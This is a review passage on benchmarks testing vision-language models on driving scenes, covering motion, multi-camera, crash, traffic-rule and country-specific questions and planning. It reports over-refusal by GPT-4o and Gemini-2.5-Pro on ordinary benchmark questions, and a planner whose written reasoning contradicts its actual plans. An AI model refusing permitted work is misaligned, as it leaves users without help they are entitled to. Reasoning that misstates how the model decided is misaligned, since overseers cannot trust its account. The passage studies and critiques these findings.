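The 31.5% and 6.0% are relative gains. The paper recommends 720p, although that was not one of the six resolutions tested. The paper's best combination used four frames of 960×540 pixels, one second apart.

The benefit of longer intervals makes physical sense because they give a car's speed more time to change. Four frames 0.2 seconds apart cover 0.6 seconds. In that time, a car braking gently at 1 metre per second squared slows only from 10 to 9.4 metres per second. If the frames are one second apart, they cover 3 seconds, and the same car slows to 7 metres per second.

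The levelling-off is harder to interpret. Brusnicki and colleagues suggest that models cannot combine information from long sequences. But when they varied the number of frames, they spaced the frames 0.2 seconds apart and joined them into a strip. Many models shrink very large images, so each frame may have lost detail as the strip grew. Ten separate images one second apart would be a fairer test of whether extra frames help.

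The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, averaged 57% across all configurations, including the tiny and single-frame ones. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for each question. The people whose scores it includes saw the frames as a moving image.

| Question | Five people | Qwen-VL-Max | All listed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the car moving, stopping or stopped? | 0.88–0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73–0.91 |
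| Is there a traffic light? | 0.79–0.89 | 0.88 | 0.61–0.90 |
| Is the road curved? | 0.62–0.74 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.73 |
| Is the car following another? | 0.62–0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29–0.63 |
| Which way is it going? | 0.42–0.58 | 0.14 | 0.08–0.33 |
| How fast is it going? | 0.32–0.49 | 0.31 | 0.12–0.32 |
| Is it speeding up or slowing down? | 0.27–0.40 | 0.12 | 0.07–0.25 |

Qwen-VL-Max matches people on questions about traffic lights and whether the car is moving, but falls far behind on direction and acceleration. It scores 57% overall, compared with 65% for the best person, but this 8-point gap understates how far it trails people on those last two.

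### Why people scored only 65%

Eight people took the VENUSS test, three with collages and five with moving images. Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 65%, even though experienced drivers should be able to tell whether a car is turning.

The display explains part of this. People averaged 63% with moving images and 58% with collages, though no one scored above 65% with either. The true difference may be larger, because the published results for one person in the collage group and one in the moving-image group are identical in every column. The best collage score is also 56% in the text but 63% in the table. If the collage entry is a copying mistake, the other two people in that group averaged about 56%. The best model, which saw mostly collages, would then be level with them.

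Some items were also impossible to answer properly. Each person's 108 items covered the full range of configurations, including single frames, in which nobody can see acceleration however the frame is displayed.

The labels are probably the larger problem. A program made them by matching keywords in the first sentence of each CoVLA caption. From "The ego vehicle is moving straight at a high speed", it concluded that the car was not accelerating, that the road did not curve and that there was no traffic light. The caption mentions none of these, but that does not show they were absent. The speed question is also difficult because people cannot know what speed separates "high" from "very high" in the captions. The team checked all 108 kinds of scenario against the videos but acknowledges that the labels may contain errors.

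People do much better on similar subjects in other benchmarks, scoring over 96% both on LingoQA and on DriveSpatial's task about road users' actions. Motion in traffic is therefore not too hard for people to judge from images. The team could look for faulty labels by comparing people's answers with each other. If people agree on an answer that differs from the label, the label is probably wrong. The question is hard or ambiguous if they give different answers.

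### Low scores from refusals

GPT-4o scored 42% on VENUSS, 13 points less than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Brusnicki and colleagues found that it often chose "none of the above". When it did give an answer, it was about as reliable as the leading models, with a precision (roughly the share of its answers that were right) of 0.60, against 0.62 for Qwen-VL-Max. The team excluded Gemini-2.5-Pro because it refused more than 90% of the time, so 57% is the best score only among the remaining models.

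Brusnicki and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's refusals to safety filters. But some refusals may have been reasonable, because a model should decline to answer a question about acceleration when it has only one frame, as with DriveAnswer's motion questions. The team could check this by counting refusals separately for single frames and longer sequences. If GPT-4o refused just as often with four clear frames, caution about the evidence would not explain the refusals.

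### Putting several cameras together

Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveSpatial*, tried to write questions that no single camera could answer. They converted the labels of five driving datasets into graphs of objects, relations and movements, from which programs generated questions for 20 tasks. If $\text{cam}(v)$ is the set of cameras that show object $v$, a question about recognising the same object in different views requires

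$$|\text{cam}(v)| \geq 2,$$

and a question about how two objects relate requires that no camera shows both:

$$\text{cam}(v_i) \cap \text{cam}(v_j) = \varnothing.$$

People checked whether each question had a correct answer, distinct options and visible objects. About 77% passed, and the team revised or discarded the rest, leaving 15,670 questions. The checking took about 160 hours, an average of at most 37 seconds per remaining question, which is a short time to review a scene with up to seven cameras and several moments.

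The table shows accuracy in percent and, for questions with numerical answers, the error (RMSE). People and the GPT models answered a sample of 1,000 questions, while Qwen3-VL answered the full set.

| | Piecing the scene together | Relations between objects | Change over time | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.2 | 85.6 | 89.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 12.7 |
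| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 | 50.6 | 47.7 | 14.3 |
| Most common answer | 32.9 | 33.9 | 30.5 | – |

The paper's main result is that people outscore GPT-5 by 28.4 points, 83.4 to 55.0. Vo and colleagues calculate these averages by adding the three accuracies, subtracting the numerical error and dividing by three, which mixes percentages with metres and object counts. This barely changes the gap between people and GPT-5, because their errors are nearly equal. But the majority baseline has no numerical error to subtract. SenseNova-SI, a model specialised in spatial tasks, therefore scores below that baseline, 30.5 to 32.5, even though its three accuracies average 35.6.

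The scores on individual tasks are more informative. GPT-5 matched people at judging whether an arrangement of objects was possible (95.9% against 94.9%) and did fairly well on relative direction (80.4% against 96.7%). It did much worse at putting the cameras in order (50.0% against 94.8%) and at imagining the scene from a viewpoint other than the car's own (44.9% against 84.7%). With about 50 questions per task, differences of a few points mean little, but the last two gaps are about 45 and 40 points. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the gaps may be smaller for current models.

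People's scores may also be slightly flattering, since the checkers had already removed questions they found implausible or impossible to see.

### Whether the questions need all the cameras

Vo and colleagues also tested models with no images, with two or four randomly chosen views, and with all views. On questions about relations between objects, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 35.8% with no images, 42.9% with two views, 48.0% with four and 50.6% with all. The team takes this rise as confirmation that the questions require several views.

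Some of the questions may not need two particular cameras. A random pair of the six cameras would include both required ones in only one case out of 15, yet two random views gave Qwen3-VL almost half the benefit of all six. The model may have ruled out options by looking at one of the objects, or found an object that appeared in more than one view. A cleaner test would withhold one required camera from each question and check whether accuracy fell to the level without images.

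Another experiment tested the team's view that the main obstacle is building a picture of the scene. The researchers gave models an overhead map of the scene, drawn from the true labels. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 54.5% on questions about change over time, but only from 50.6% to 52.2% on questions about relations between objects. The paper reports an average gain of 8.27 points, but its component scores give 4.3. Even with an accurate map, the model remained more than 30 points behind people. Either it could not read the map well or it has trouble reasoning about positions it has been given.

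Asking models to reason step by step did not help either. It lowered Qwen3-VL's average on DriveSpatial by 1.6 points, and Tian and colleagues found losses of 6 to 14 points for four of their five models. These are all older or small models, and many newer ones are trained to reason before they answer.

### Reading positions from the model's features

A wrong answer about distance doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to put it into words. The Qwen-Drive team approached this by attaching a separate network, a 3D perception head, to Qwen3.5-4B. The head takes in the image features as they leave the vision encoder and after they pass through the language model, along with the position and angle of each camera. From these, it produces 3D boxes around objects, a map of the road and an estimate of which parts of the surrounding space are occupied.

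The team first trained only the head and kept the model frozen, or unchanged by training, so the head's success depended on what the model's features already contained. The team later trained both together. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) for detecting objects in nuScenes. Finding more of the objects with fewer false detections raises the score. A detection counts if its centre is within a set distance of the labelled centre, and the score averages results over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

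| Set-up | mAP |
|---|---|
| Head on the frozen model, trained on nuScenes | 35.60 |
| Head on the frozen model, trained on nuScenes and OpenScene | 33.49 |
| Head and model trained together on both, with driving questions | 43.95 |
| Dedicated detector with an older image network (ResNet-50) | 35.34 |
| Same detector, starting from Qwen's vision encoder | 41.94 |

The head had stopped improving on the frozen model, so the later gain of more than 10 points came from changing the model's features. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* concludes that features learned from images and text do not directly expose the 3D structure that driving requires. These features still contain useful 3D information, since a head on the frozen model did as well as a dedicated detector with the older network before the team had adapted the model to driving.

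Part of that success may come from the head, a trained network of some size that can learn where cars usually are and how the cameras are mounted. The head trained only on nuScenes scored 16.14 on OpenScene, where the cars have eight cameras instead of six, while one trained on both datasets scored 40.57. Attaching the same head to an untrained image network would show how much it can achieve by itself, but the team does not report this test. The poor result is also ambiguous, since the features could contain depth in a form that this head can't extract.

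The head also has access to features from before the language model, so it might locate a cyclist using information that the language model then loses or ignores. Better spatial features did not lead to better answers when the team added training for 3D perception. The model averaged 69.43 on driving question-answering with the added training and 70.07 when trained on driving questions alone. Its planning rating rose only from 7.91 to 7.96, too little to draw conclusions from.

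A more direct test would compare the head's estimates with the model's answers about the same objects. If the head places a cyclist 12 metres away and the model answers 30, the position was available in the features but the model did not use it. If both give 12, the tester could alter the features until the head gives 30, then ask the model again. There is good reason to think the model was using the position the head had found only if the model's answer also changes.

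## Testing rare dangers, traffic rules and unfamiliar countries

A model can have a high average score on ordinary drives and still fail whenever something goes wrong. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern a danger. Model A gets 98% of the ordinary questions right but none of the ones about danger, while model B gets 96% and 80%. Their total scores are

$$0.99 \times 98 + 0.01 \times 0 = 97.0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99 \times 96 + 0.01 \times 80 = 95.8.$$

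A model can rank above another even though it misses every danger. Developers want reasoning mainly for situations that are rare in ordinary driving, such as an imminent crash, an unclear right of way or a foreign road sign. Several benchmarks therefore focus on these situations.

### Crashes and near-crashes

*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVBench, a benchmark built from an American study that recorded more than a million hours of everyday driving between 2010 and 2013. Analysts had already found the crashes and near-crashes in these recordings and described each with 75 variables. DVBench has 4,000 five-second clips, of which 2,000 show normal driving, 1,600 show a crash and 400 show a near-crash. Its 10,000 multiple-choice questions cover 25 abilities in ten groups, five for perception (such as weather and road layout) and five for reasoning (such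 as risk and who caused the event).

Many models favour one answer position, such as the first. DVBench therefore presents each four-option question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always chooses the first option scores 25% if each question is presented once, but 0% under this rule. Random guessing scores $(1/4)^4$, or 0.4%.

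The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 14 models. In the last column, the prompt also defined technical terms, such as "junction".

| Model | Asked once | Right in every order | Right in every order, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 45.0 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| MiniCPM-V | 46.0 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 42.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.2 | 10.6 | 25.1 |
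| LLaMA-VID-7B | 24.9 | 6.4 | 9.2 |

Repeating each question with the options reordered shows a much clearer difference between the two Qwen models than asking it once. But adding definitions alone more than doubled the smaller model's score, so the 10.6% it scored without them partly reflected unfamiliar vocabulary. With definitions, the best score on environmental conditions was 76.7%, while no model scored above about 31% on manoeuvres or spatial relations.

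The paper's main finding, that no model reached 40%, is hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues removed questions that all their trial models got right or all got wrong, so the scores depend partly on this filter. The test also seems to be much smaller than the full benchmark. After training on 2,880 DVBench questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 36.04%, which matches 102 correct answers out of 283, and nearly all the other overall scores also fit a total of 283. If that is the number of test questions, the top two models in the table are about three questions apart. All 14 models are now outdated.

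Newer models do better on accidents but still make many mistakes. In two sets of results from *AccidentBench* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 48.34 and 54.86, compared with 36.99 and 42.17 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 36.46 in the first set but almost matched GPT-5 in the second, with 54.56.

### What a crash clip gives away

Clips in a crash collection are chosen because something went wrong, so a model that has learned this can predict trouble without recognising any danger. DashBench, for example, has no uneventful clips, so GPT-5's detection score of 97.83% doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

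False alarms matter because danger is rare on the road. Suppose a model flags 95% of crash clips and 10% of ordinary ones. It would score 95% on a test made up only of crashes, but on a road where one clip in 10,000 leads to a crash, it would flag about 1,000 harmless clips for each crash clip.

The clips can contain other clues. If they always end just after the impact, a model can use the timing to predict it. Dashcam videos from the internet may have captions or watermarks that footage of ordinary test drives lacks. A model can also infer from the question "What caused the collision?" that there was one, which a more neutral question such as "Does the driver need to react, and to what?" avoids.

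The best control is an uneventful clip of the same length and image quality, ideally from the same car on the same road a few minutes earlier. The model should get the same question about both clips. A tester can then give credit for a pair only if the model identifies the danger in one clip and reports none in the other. Near-crashes are a useful second control for questions about the outcome, because the build-up is similar to that of a crash but no collision follows.

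DVBench comes closest to this design. Half of its clips show normal driving, apparently from the same 2,000 videos as the crashes and near-crashes, and the team cropped out time stamps and black borders. But its main results combine all the clips, so they don't show how often a model reports danger in a normal one. Oh and Lee reported results for ordinary clips separately, and found that their training had made a model brake more often without making it better at identifying the danger.

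### Traffic rules in text and in pictures

A driver who can spot every vehicle at a junction must also know who goes first. Wei and colleagues tested models' knowledge of such traffic rules with DriveQA, their set of handbook questions and mostly simulated pictures. GPT-4o got 91.96% of the text questions right when it reasoned step by step and was given relevant handbook passages. It scored 97.27% on right of way and lane choice at intersections, but only 76.72% on speed and distance limits.

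Right-of-way questions were much harder with pictures than with text. GPT-4o recognised about 94% of signs but answered only 51% to 60% of the picture questions on right of way correctly, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle. The text questions describe the junction, whereas with pictures the model has to work out the layout itself. The text and picture questions also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of vision alone, but it is consistent with the weakness in spatial reasoning found in other benchmarks.

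Training on DriveQA sharply raised the scores of small models. Llama-3.1-8B, given handbook passages both before and after training, rose from 60.79% to 87.62% on the text questions, though it still got only 72.73% of the questions about limits right. On the picture questions, the 2-billion-parameter Mini-InternVL rose from 41.82% to 86.59%.

Training helped less on real images. After training, Mini-InternVL recognised more than 90% of the simulated signs, but its score on real street photographs rose only from 57.25% to 68.61%. GPT-4o scored 84.73% on the photographs without training on DriveQA.

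The effect on driving tasks was mixed. On nuScenes, training on DriveQA reduced the average distance between the planned path and the recorded path from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model, but only from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for another. The team also used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes in which a model must choose suitable actions and the reasons for them. The table shows overall F1 scores for InternVL-2.5-8B.

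| Training | Actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.222 |
| DriveQA only | 0.410 | 0.185 |
| BDD-OIA only | 0.707 | 0.502 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.545 |

Training on DriveQA alone made the model worse at both tasks, but adding DriveQA to training on BDD-OIA brought a small improvement. Training on traffic rules therefore seems to help only when the model is also trained on the task itself.

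### From reading signs to making decisions

A wrong decision at a junction can start with a misread sign, a sign matched to the wrong lane or a misjudged pedestrian. VLADBench, the work of Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, has five levels that help a tester find out where a model's difficulties begin:

1. Traffic knowledge: what a sign, light or road marking means, and who has right of way.
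2. Recognition: which vehicles, people, lanes and obstacles are present.
3. Relations: for example, which traffic light applies to which lane.
4. Intentions and behaviour: for example, whether a cyclist is about to cut in.
5. Decisions: what the ego vehicle should do, and along what path.

The benchmark has about 12,000 questions on 2,000 still images and 3,000 video clips. The team picked the scenes by hand from 12 public datasets. Some questions at the last level require memory. For example, a lorry may hide a sign at the end of a clip, so the model has to recall the sign from earlier frames.

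Only one of the 20 models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored above 60. The models had particular difficulty with traffic signals, relations, intentions and short-term decisions, so the problems start well before the final decision. Training on driving data from a narrow range of tasks improved some skills but often weakened broader ones.

Scores at different levels are not strictly comparable. Multiple-choice questions have between four and ten options, and other tasks require boxes, lists of relations or paths. The scores also combine accuracy with other measures, such as whether the model follows the required answer format. A lower score at level 3 than at level 2 may therefore reflect a harder format, so it is safer to compare two models at the same level.

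### One picture, two right answers

Most driving tests treat traffic rules as if they were the same everywhere, but the correct answer can depend on the country. In one example, a car waits at a red light in a country where traffic keeps left. It is in the left lane with its left indicator on, and a cyclist is approaching from the right. There is no arrow signal or sign about turning on red. The question is "What may I do?"

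- (A) Turn left now, because the cyclist has to wait for me.
- (B) Give way to the cyclist, then turn left on red.
- (C) Wait for the green light, then turn left if the way is clear.
- (D) Go straight on once the cyclist has passed.

In the United Kingdom, the answer is C. The Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic* requires drivers to wait behind the stop line at a red light. In India, B is also correct. The national regulations reproduced in Kerala Police's *Circular No. 15/2018* (2018) let drivers turn left on red after giving way to traffic from the right and to pedestrians and cyclists crossing on the left, unless a sign or signal forbids it. Delhi Traffic Police give drivers the same advice.

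Indian drivers may also choose to wait, so the question needs more precise wording. Asking "What is the earliest I may turn?" makes B the only correct answer for India and C the only correct answer for the United Kingdom. With the original wording, a model that always answered "wait" would give a defensible answer in both countries even if it had learned neither rule.

To choose correctly, the model has to identify the country, know its rule, see the red light and the cyclist, and apply the rule to them. A tester can separate these steps by asking the question three times, first with the picture alone, then with the country named, and then with the rule supplied. If the model succeeds only once the country is named, it probably hadn't recognised the country. If it succeeds only once the rule is supplied, it probably didn't know the rule. If it still fails, it may have misread the picture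 or applied the rule badly. Asking separately what colour the light is can help distinguish these two errors.

### Gaps between six countries

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions of this kind, created from public recordings in China, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and India. The prompts never name the country. Three of the four question types cover perception, prediction and planning. The fourth, region, requires the model to identify the country and answer a question about its rules, even if the picture doesn't show the answer. One such question is what a school warning sign looks like in that country.

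A language model checked whether each answer depended on local rules. It kept the scene and the question but replaced the rule with the corresponding one from each of the other five countries. The team discarded any question whose answer never changed.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one of the models, InternVL3-8B, without any rules in the prompt. Random guessing among four options would be about 25% accurate.

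| Question type | China | US | UK | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75.3 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 17.6 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Prediction | 67.2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| Planning | 64.7 | 83.0 | 73.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Region | 48.6 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

The most striking result is the 76-point gap between the model's perception scores for the United States and Japan, and two Qwen models show similar gaps. Japan also has the highest planning score in the table, so the model isn't bad at Japan in general. The Japanese questions are mostly about road signs, and a Japanese stop sign is a red inverted triangle. The model's perception score for Japan is below random guessing, which suggests that it kept making the same mistake, perhaps confusing this sign with the give-way sign of other countries. Each country has a different mix of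 questions, so the gaps reflect the choice of questions as well as the models' knowledge of the country.

People checked only some of the questions that the abstract calls "human-validated". Experts reviewed a random tenth of the candidates while the team adjusted a prompt for Claude, which eventually agreed with the experts 91% of the time. Claude then judged all 5,873 candidates and accepted 4,961, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Most of the final questions therefore probably depend on Claude's judgement.

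The rules behind the questions contain at least one contradiction. The benchmark's list of traffic situations treats turning on red as forbidden by default in India, while its Indian handbook correctly permits a left turn on red. The team used both documents to make and check the questions, so some questions about India may have the wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues report no human scores, so it is unclear how well a British driver would do on the Japanese questions. In *Robusto-2*, people from Lima and New York answer questions about footage from both cities, which could help with this kind of comparison.

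### Not knowing the rule or not seeing the sign

To find out why models fail, Ma and colleagues added the relevant rule to the prompt, with the country's name removed. InternVL3's accuracy on Japanese perception rose from 17.6% to 95.8%, and its overall accuracy from 61.0% to 77.2%. The team concludes that models often detect the sign but lack knowledge of the local rule.

The tests without images make this conclusion less certain. The table gives InternVL3's overall accuracy in percent.

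| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 48.5 | 65.5 |
| With the image | 61.0 | 77.2 |

Supplying the rules raised the model's score by 16 points with the picture and 17 without it. If the model had seen the signs and lacked only the rules, the gain should have been much larger with the picture. Some rules may give away the answer. For example, a model can use a rule that describes the local stop sign to answer a question about what the sign looks like, without seeing the picture.

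The gain is also concentrated in the Japanese perception questions, which account for almost half of InternVL3's total improvement on the benchmark. The published percentages imply that there are about 495 of these questions, and that the rules raised the number the model got right from 87 to 474.

The team next supplied an irrelevant rule from the same country's handbook. Accuracy was much lower than with the correct rule, which the team interprets as a sign that models rely on a supplied rule whether or not it fits the scene. But when InternVL3's scores are weighted by the number of questions of each type, its accuracy is 57.0% with the irrelevant rule and 57.4% with step-by-step reasoning and no rule. The irrelevant rule therefore did little harm overall, and most of the drop came from losing the help of the correct rule.

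The team also sorted about 500 mistakes by hand into four types: misreading the picture, misidentifying the country, lacking knowledge of the rule, and reasoning incorrectly. Lack of knowledge of the rule accounted for 84% of InternVL3's sampled mistakes in Japan and 77% in India. This breakdown supports the team's explanation more directly than the scores do, though it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what led to the answer.

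Naming the country without giving the rule would have been a useful further test. Ma and colleagues withhold the country because looking up rules by name doesn't demonstrate visual understanding. That makes sense for a test of vision, but satellite positioning usually gives a real car's location, so its developers could supply the local handbook and leave the model to find the relevant rule. When given the country's full handbook instead of the single relevant rule, InternVL3 did about as well, but Qwen3-VL-8B's planning accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.5%.

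### When rare cases become training data

A public benchmark of rare cases is also an attractive source of training material. Ma and colleagues used theirs to train two models to give the same answers without the handbook that the original models gave with it. Without rules in the prompt, InternVL3's score rose from 61.0% to 77.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 57.9% to 75.7%.

The models were trained on all 5,053 test questions and their pictures, though the team points out that the training answers came from a model with access to the handbook, not from the official answers. The results show that a model can learn the rules needed for these questions, but not that it would apply them to a new Japanese street. Testing that would require keeping some drives, or preferably some cities, out of the training.

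Benchmarks built from older public datasets can have the same problem even if no one has trained on their questions, because a model may have learned from the same recordings with different questions. VLADBench uses scenes from nuScenes, LingoQA and other datasets, and GeoDrive-Bench takes its Singapore and UK scenes from nuScenes and LingoQA. Developers who report scores should therefore list the recordings they trained on as well as the question sets.

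Benchmark builders can keep a test set private and release only examples, but then outsiders can't check the labels, and every withheld crash is one fewer to learn from. Crash clips could take years to replace, while ordinary driving is easy to record again, so it makes sense to publish the common types of crash and keep the rarest for testing. The private set also needs matched uneventful clips, or a model could score well by predicting a crash every time.

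## Whether good answers carry over to driving

There are two separate issues: whether models that answer questions about road scenes better also drive better, and whether a model's plan depends on the reasoning it writes before planning. Training on questions could improve a model's vision, and therefore its driving, even if its written reasoning has no effect on its plan. A model could also drive badly because its plan closely follows written reasoning that is wrong.

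### Better answers and better decisions

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in January 2026 as AutoDriDM, tested 11 models with 6,650 multiple-choice questions about front-camera images. The questions have three levels. At the object level, the model picks the object that most affects the driving decision and judges the state of a given object. Scene-level questions cover weather, light and special factors such as roadworks. At the decision level, the model chooses the best action and judges whether a given action is safe.

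For each model, the team calculated how closely success on one task was correlated with success on another. Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The team concluded that better perception does not reliably lead to better decisions.

These correlations compare one model's answers across images to measure whether a model that spots the right object in an image is also more likely to choose the right action there. Single answers are noisy, since a model can guess an action correctly or misread a question, so the correlations would be low even if the two abilities were related.

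Across the 11 models, however, those with higher average scores on the two object tasks also tend to have higher averages on the two decision tasks, perhaps only because stronger models do better at most things. The correlation, calculated from the published results, is about 0.70, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. In one exception, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the most important object more often than the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA (65.58% of cases against 45.88%) but the best action less often (40.87% against 51.60%).

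*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether correct answers help models choose an action, by including those answers in the prompt. The benchmark, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, has 16,185 questions on 2,610 driving scenarios. The correct action is the one the driver took, and people removed mistakes and illegal manoeuvres. Twelve models chose an action based on three consecutive frames, the car's speed and the navigation instruction. In some settings, the prompt also included answered questions about what was visible ("vision") or what it meant for the car ("language").

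| Help in the prompt | Average accuracy | Loss compared with full help |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 90.7% | – |
| Language only | 87.4% | 3.3 points |
| Vision only | 86.6% | 4.1 points |
| None | 82.7% | 8.0 points |

The paper describes these losses as the effect of removing vision or language input, but the models received the frames in every setting, so the results don't measure how much the models need the images. The results show that correct information about a scene improves decisions, since full help cut the error rate from 17.3% to 9.3%. Some of that information nearly states the answer. In one example, it states that the lane ahead is closed and the right lane is clear, and the correct action is to change to the right lane.

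The separate scores for traffic lights are a reason not to assume that a model will act on what it recognises. GPT-4.1 had the highest detection score of the 12 models, 67.2%, but chose the right action in only 61.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini scored 58.0% on detection and 88.0% on actions.

In both benchmarks, a "decision" is still an answer to a question. The answer doesn't move a car, so the benchmarks don't test whether a model can handle the results of its choice.

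### A planner that needed neither images nor reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tested whether a model's driving plans depend on its stated reasoning. They first built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan recordings. It covers 61 types of situation and oversamples the rarer ones.

Each sample has images from eight cameras at a single moment, along with the car's current state, its path over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The model has to write its reasoning and then give the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning with access to the scene labels and the recorded path. People reviewed about 5,000 samples and sent back only two, though they could not check whether the stated reasons matched the driver's.

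Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on several versions of the data, each missing different parts, and tested the resulting models on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

| Images | Reasoning | Ego-state priors | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.38 | 92.56 | 2.15% |
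| Yes | No | All | 92.60 | 92.58 | 2.55% |
| No | No | All | 92.54 | 92.92 | 2.45% |
| Yes | Yes | All but the past path | 87.93 | 82.82 | 5.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 81.32 | 57.70 | 5.27% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 79.19 | 54.56 | 6.58% |

The model without images or reasoning did about as well as the one with both. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without them had a closed-loop score of 95.06, against 95.27 for the full model. It could not detect the pedestrian, but the car's low speed and past braking probably indicated that the car should wait. The two models' scores were also similar in difficult scenarios, such as turns and lane changes, and with a second base model, LLaVA-1.6.

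During the test, the team also replaced the full model's input images with those of a contradictory scene, which left the closed-loop score at 92.27. Replacing the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario left the score at 92.17.

Further training with rewards did not strengthen the link between reasoning and planning. This training rewarded the model for accurate positions and speeds and for writing its reasoning in the required form, and the closed-loop score afterwards was 91.74. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are decoupled, meaning the models learn to plan from the ego-state priors and produce the reasoning as a by-product.

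### How far the scores support this

The closed-loop test was easier to pass without visual input than its name suggests, because other road users repeated their recorded movements instead of reacting to the car. A model that drove much as the human driver had would therefore find the same gaps in traffic.

The plans also covered only three seconds. A car braking from 50 km/h at 3 metres per second squared takes 4.6 seconds to stop, so a model could overlook a hazard and still not reach it before the plan ended. The closed-loop score combines eight measures, including collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, but none covers running a red light.

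The low score without ego-state priors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the priors took away information that any driver needs. Still images from one moment do not show how fast a car is moving, and no driver can know whether to turn at a junction without a route. Real cars measure their own speed accurately, and a planner should trust that measurement.

The team never trained a model that lacked both the priors and the reasoning, so it is unknown whether reasoning helps when the priors don't determine the plan. With the priors, text alone scored 92.54, which left little room for reasoning to improve the result.

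The tests with replaced images and decisions avoid some of these problems. A model that relied on the images should have planned badly when they showed the wrong scene, but this one did not, which is a fault in the model however easy the test was. The test with the replaced decision is less conclusive, because the rest of the reasoning still described the true scene and the model may have followed that instead. The team also reports only scores, and a plan can change noticeably without losing points. For example, the open-loop score counts a three-second plan as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the recorded path.

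These results arise because both the training and the test data come from ordinary drives, in which a car's recent motion largely determines its path over the next three seconds. A model can therefore learn to predict that path with little use of the images, and the test can't penalise it for doing so.

The earlier finding that a planner without sensors could win open-loop tests on nuScenes has a similar explanation. In about three quarters of the frames, the car only has to keep going straight. Song and colleagues show that the same shortcut can work in a closed-loop test if other traffic doesn't react and the plans are short.

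### The sideways-velocity probe

To detect this reliance without training new models, Song and colleagues add a false sideways component to the velocity in the prompt. If a car travels at speed $v$, the false component is $\delta v$. They then measure the distance $d_i$ by which the end of the planned path moves in each of $n$ scenarios. The first measure, the mean final deviation, is the average of these distances:

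$$\text{MFD} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

The second, the relative intervention degree, divides each deviation by the distance that the false velocity would carry the car over the plan's duration $T$:

$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d_1}{\delta v_1 T} + \dots + \frac{d_n}{\delta v_n T}\right)$$

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second with $\delta = 0.1$, the false component is 1 metre per second, or 3 metres over three seconds. The RID is 1 if the end of the plan moves by 3 metres, and 0 if the false component has no effect on the plan.

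The team tested the model that had gone through reward-based training on 300 scenarios.

| False sideways velocity ($\delta$) | MFD | RID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

GPT-4o, which the team did not train on driving, had an MFD of 2.55 metres and a RID of 1.35 at $\delta = 0.1$. Two other models, trained with a reward for mentioning relevant objects in the scene, were still sensitive to the false velocity, with RIDs of 1.99 and 1.61.

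Images from one moment show the car's position and heading but not whether it is drifting sideways, so a model could use them and still not detect the false velocity, although Song and colleagues argue that such a model would ignore or correct it. A RID near 1 could therefore mean only that the model relied on the velocity it was given. A RID of 2 is harder to explain this way, because the plan moves twice as far as the false drift would carry the car. At $\delta = 0.1$, the average shift is almost 6 metres, which is wider than a lane.

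Such a prompt is also unusual because it describes a car moving about 6 degrees off its heading. Part of the reaction may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from normal reliance on ego-state priors.

A second probe mirrors the sideways part of the car's past path, so a drift to the left becomes a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too. The team read the reward-trained model's outputs and found that the reasoning still supported the original direction in every tested sample. This is better evidence of a gap between reasoning and planning, because the two outputs contradict each other.

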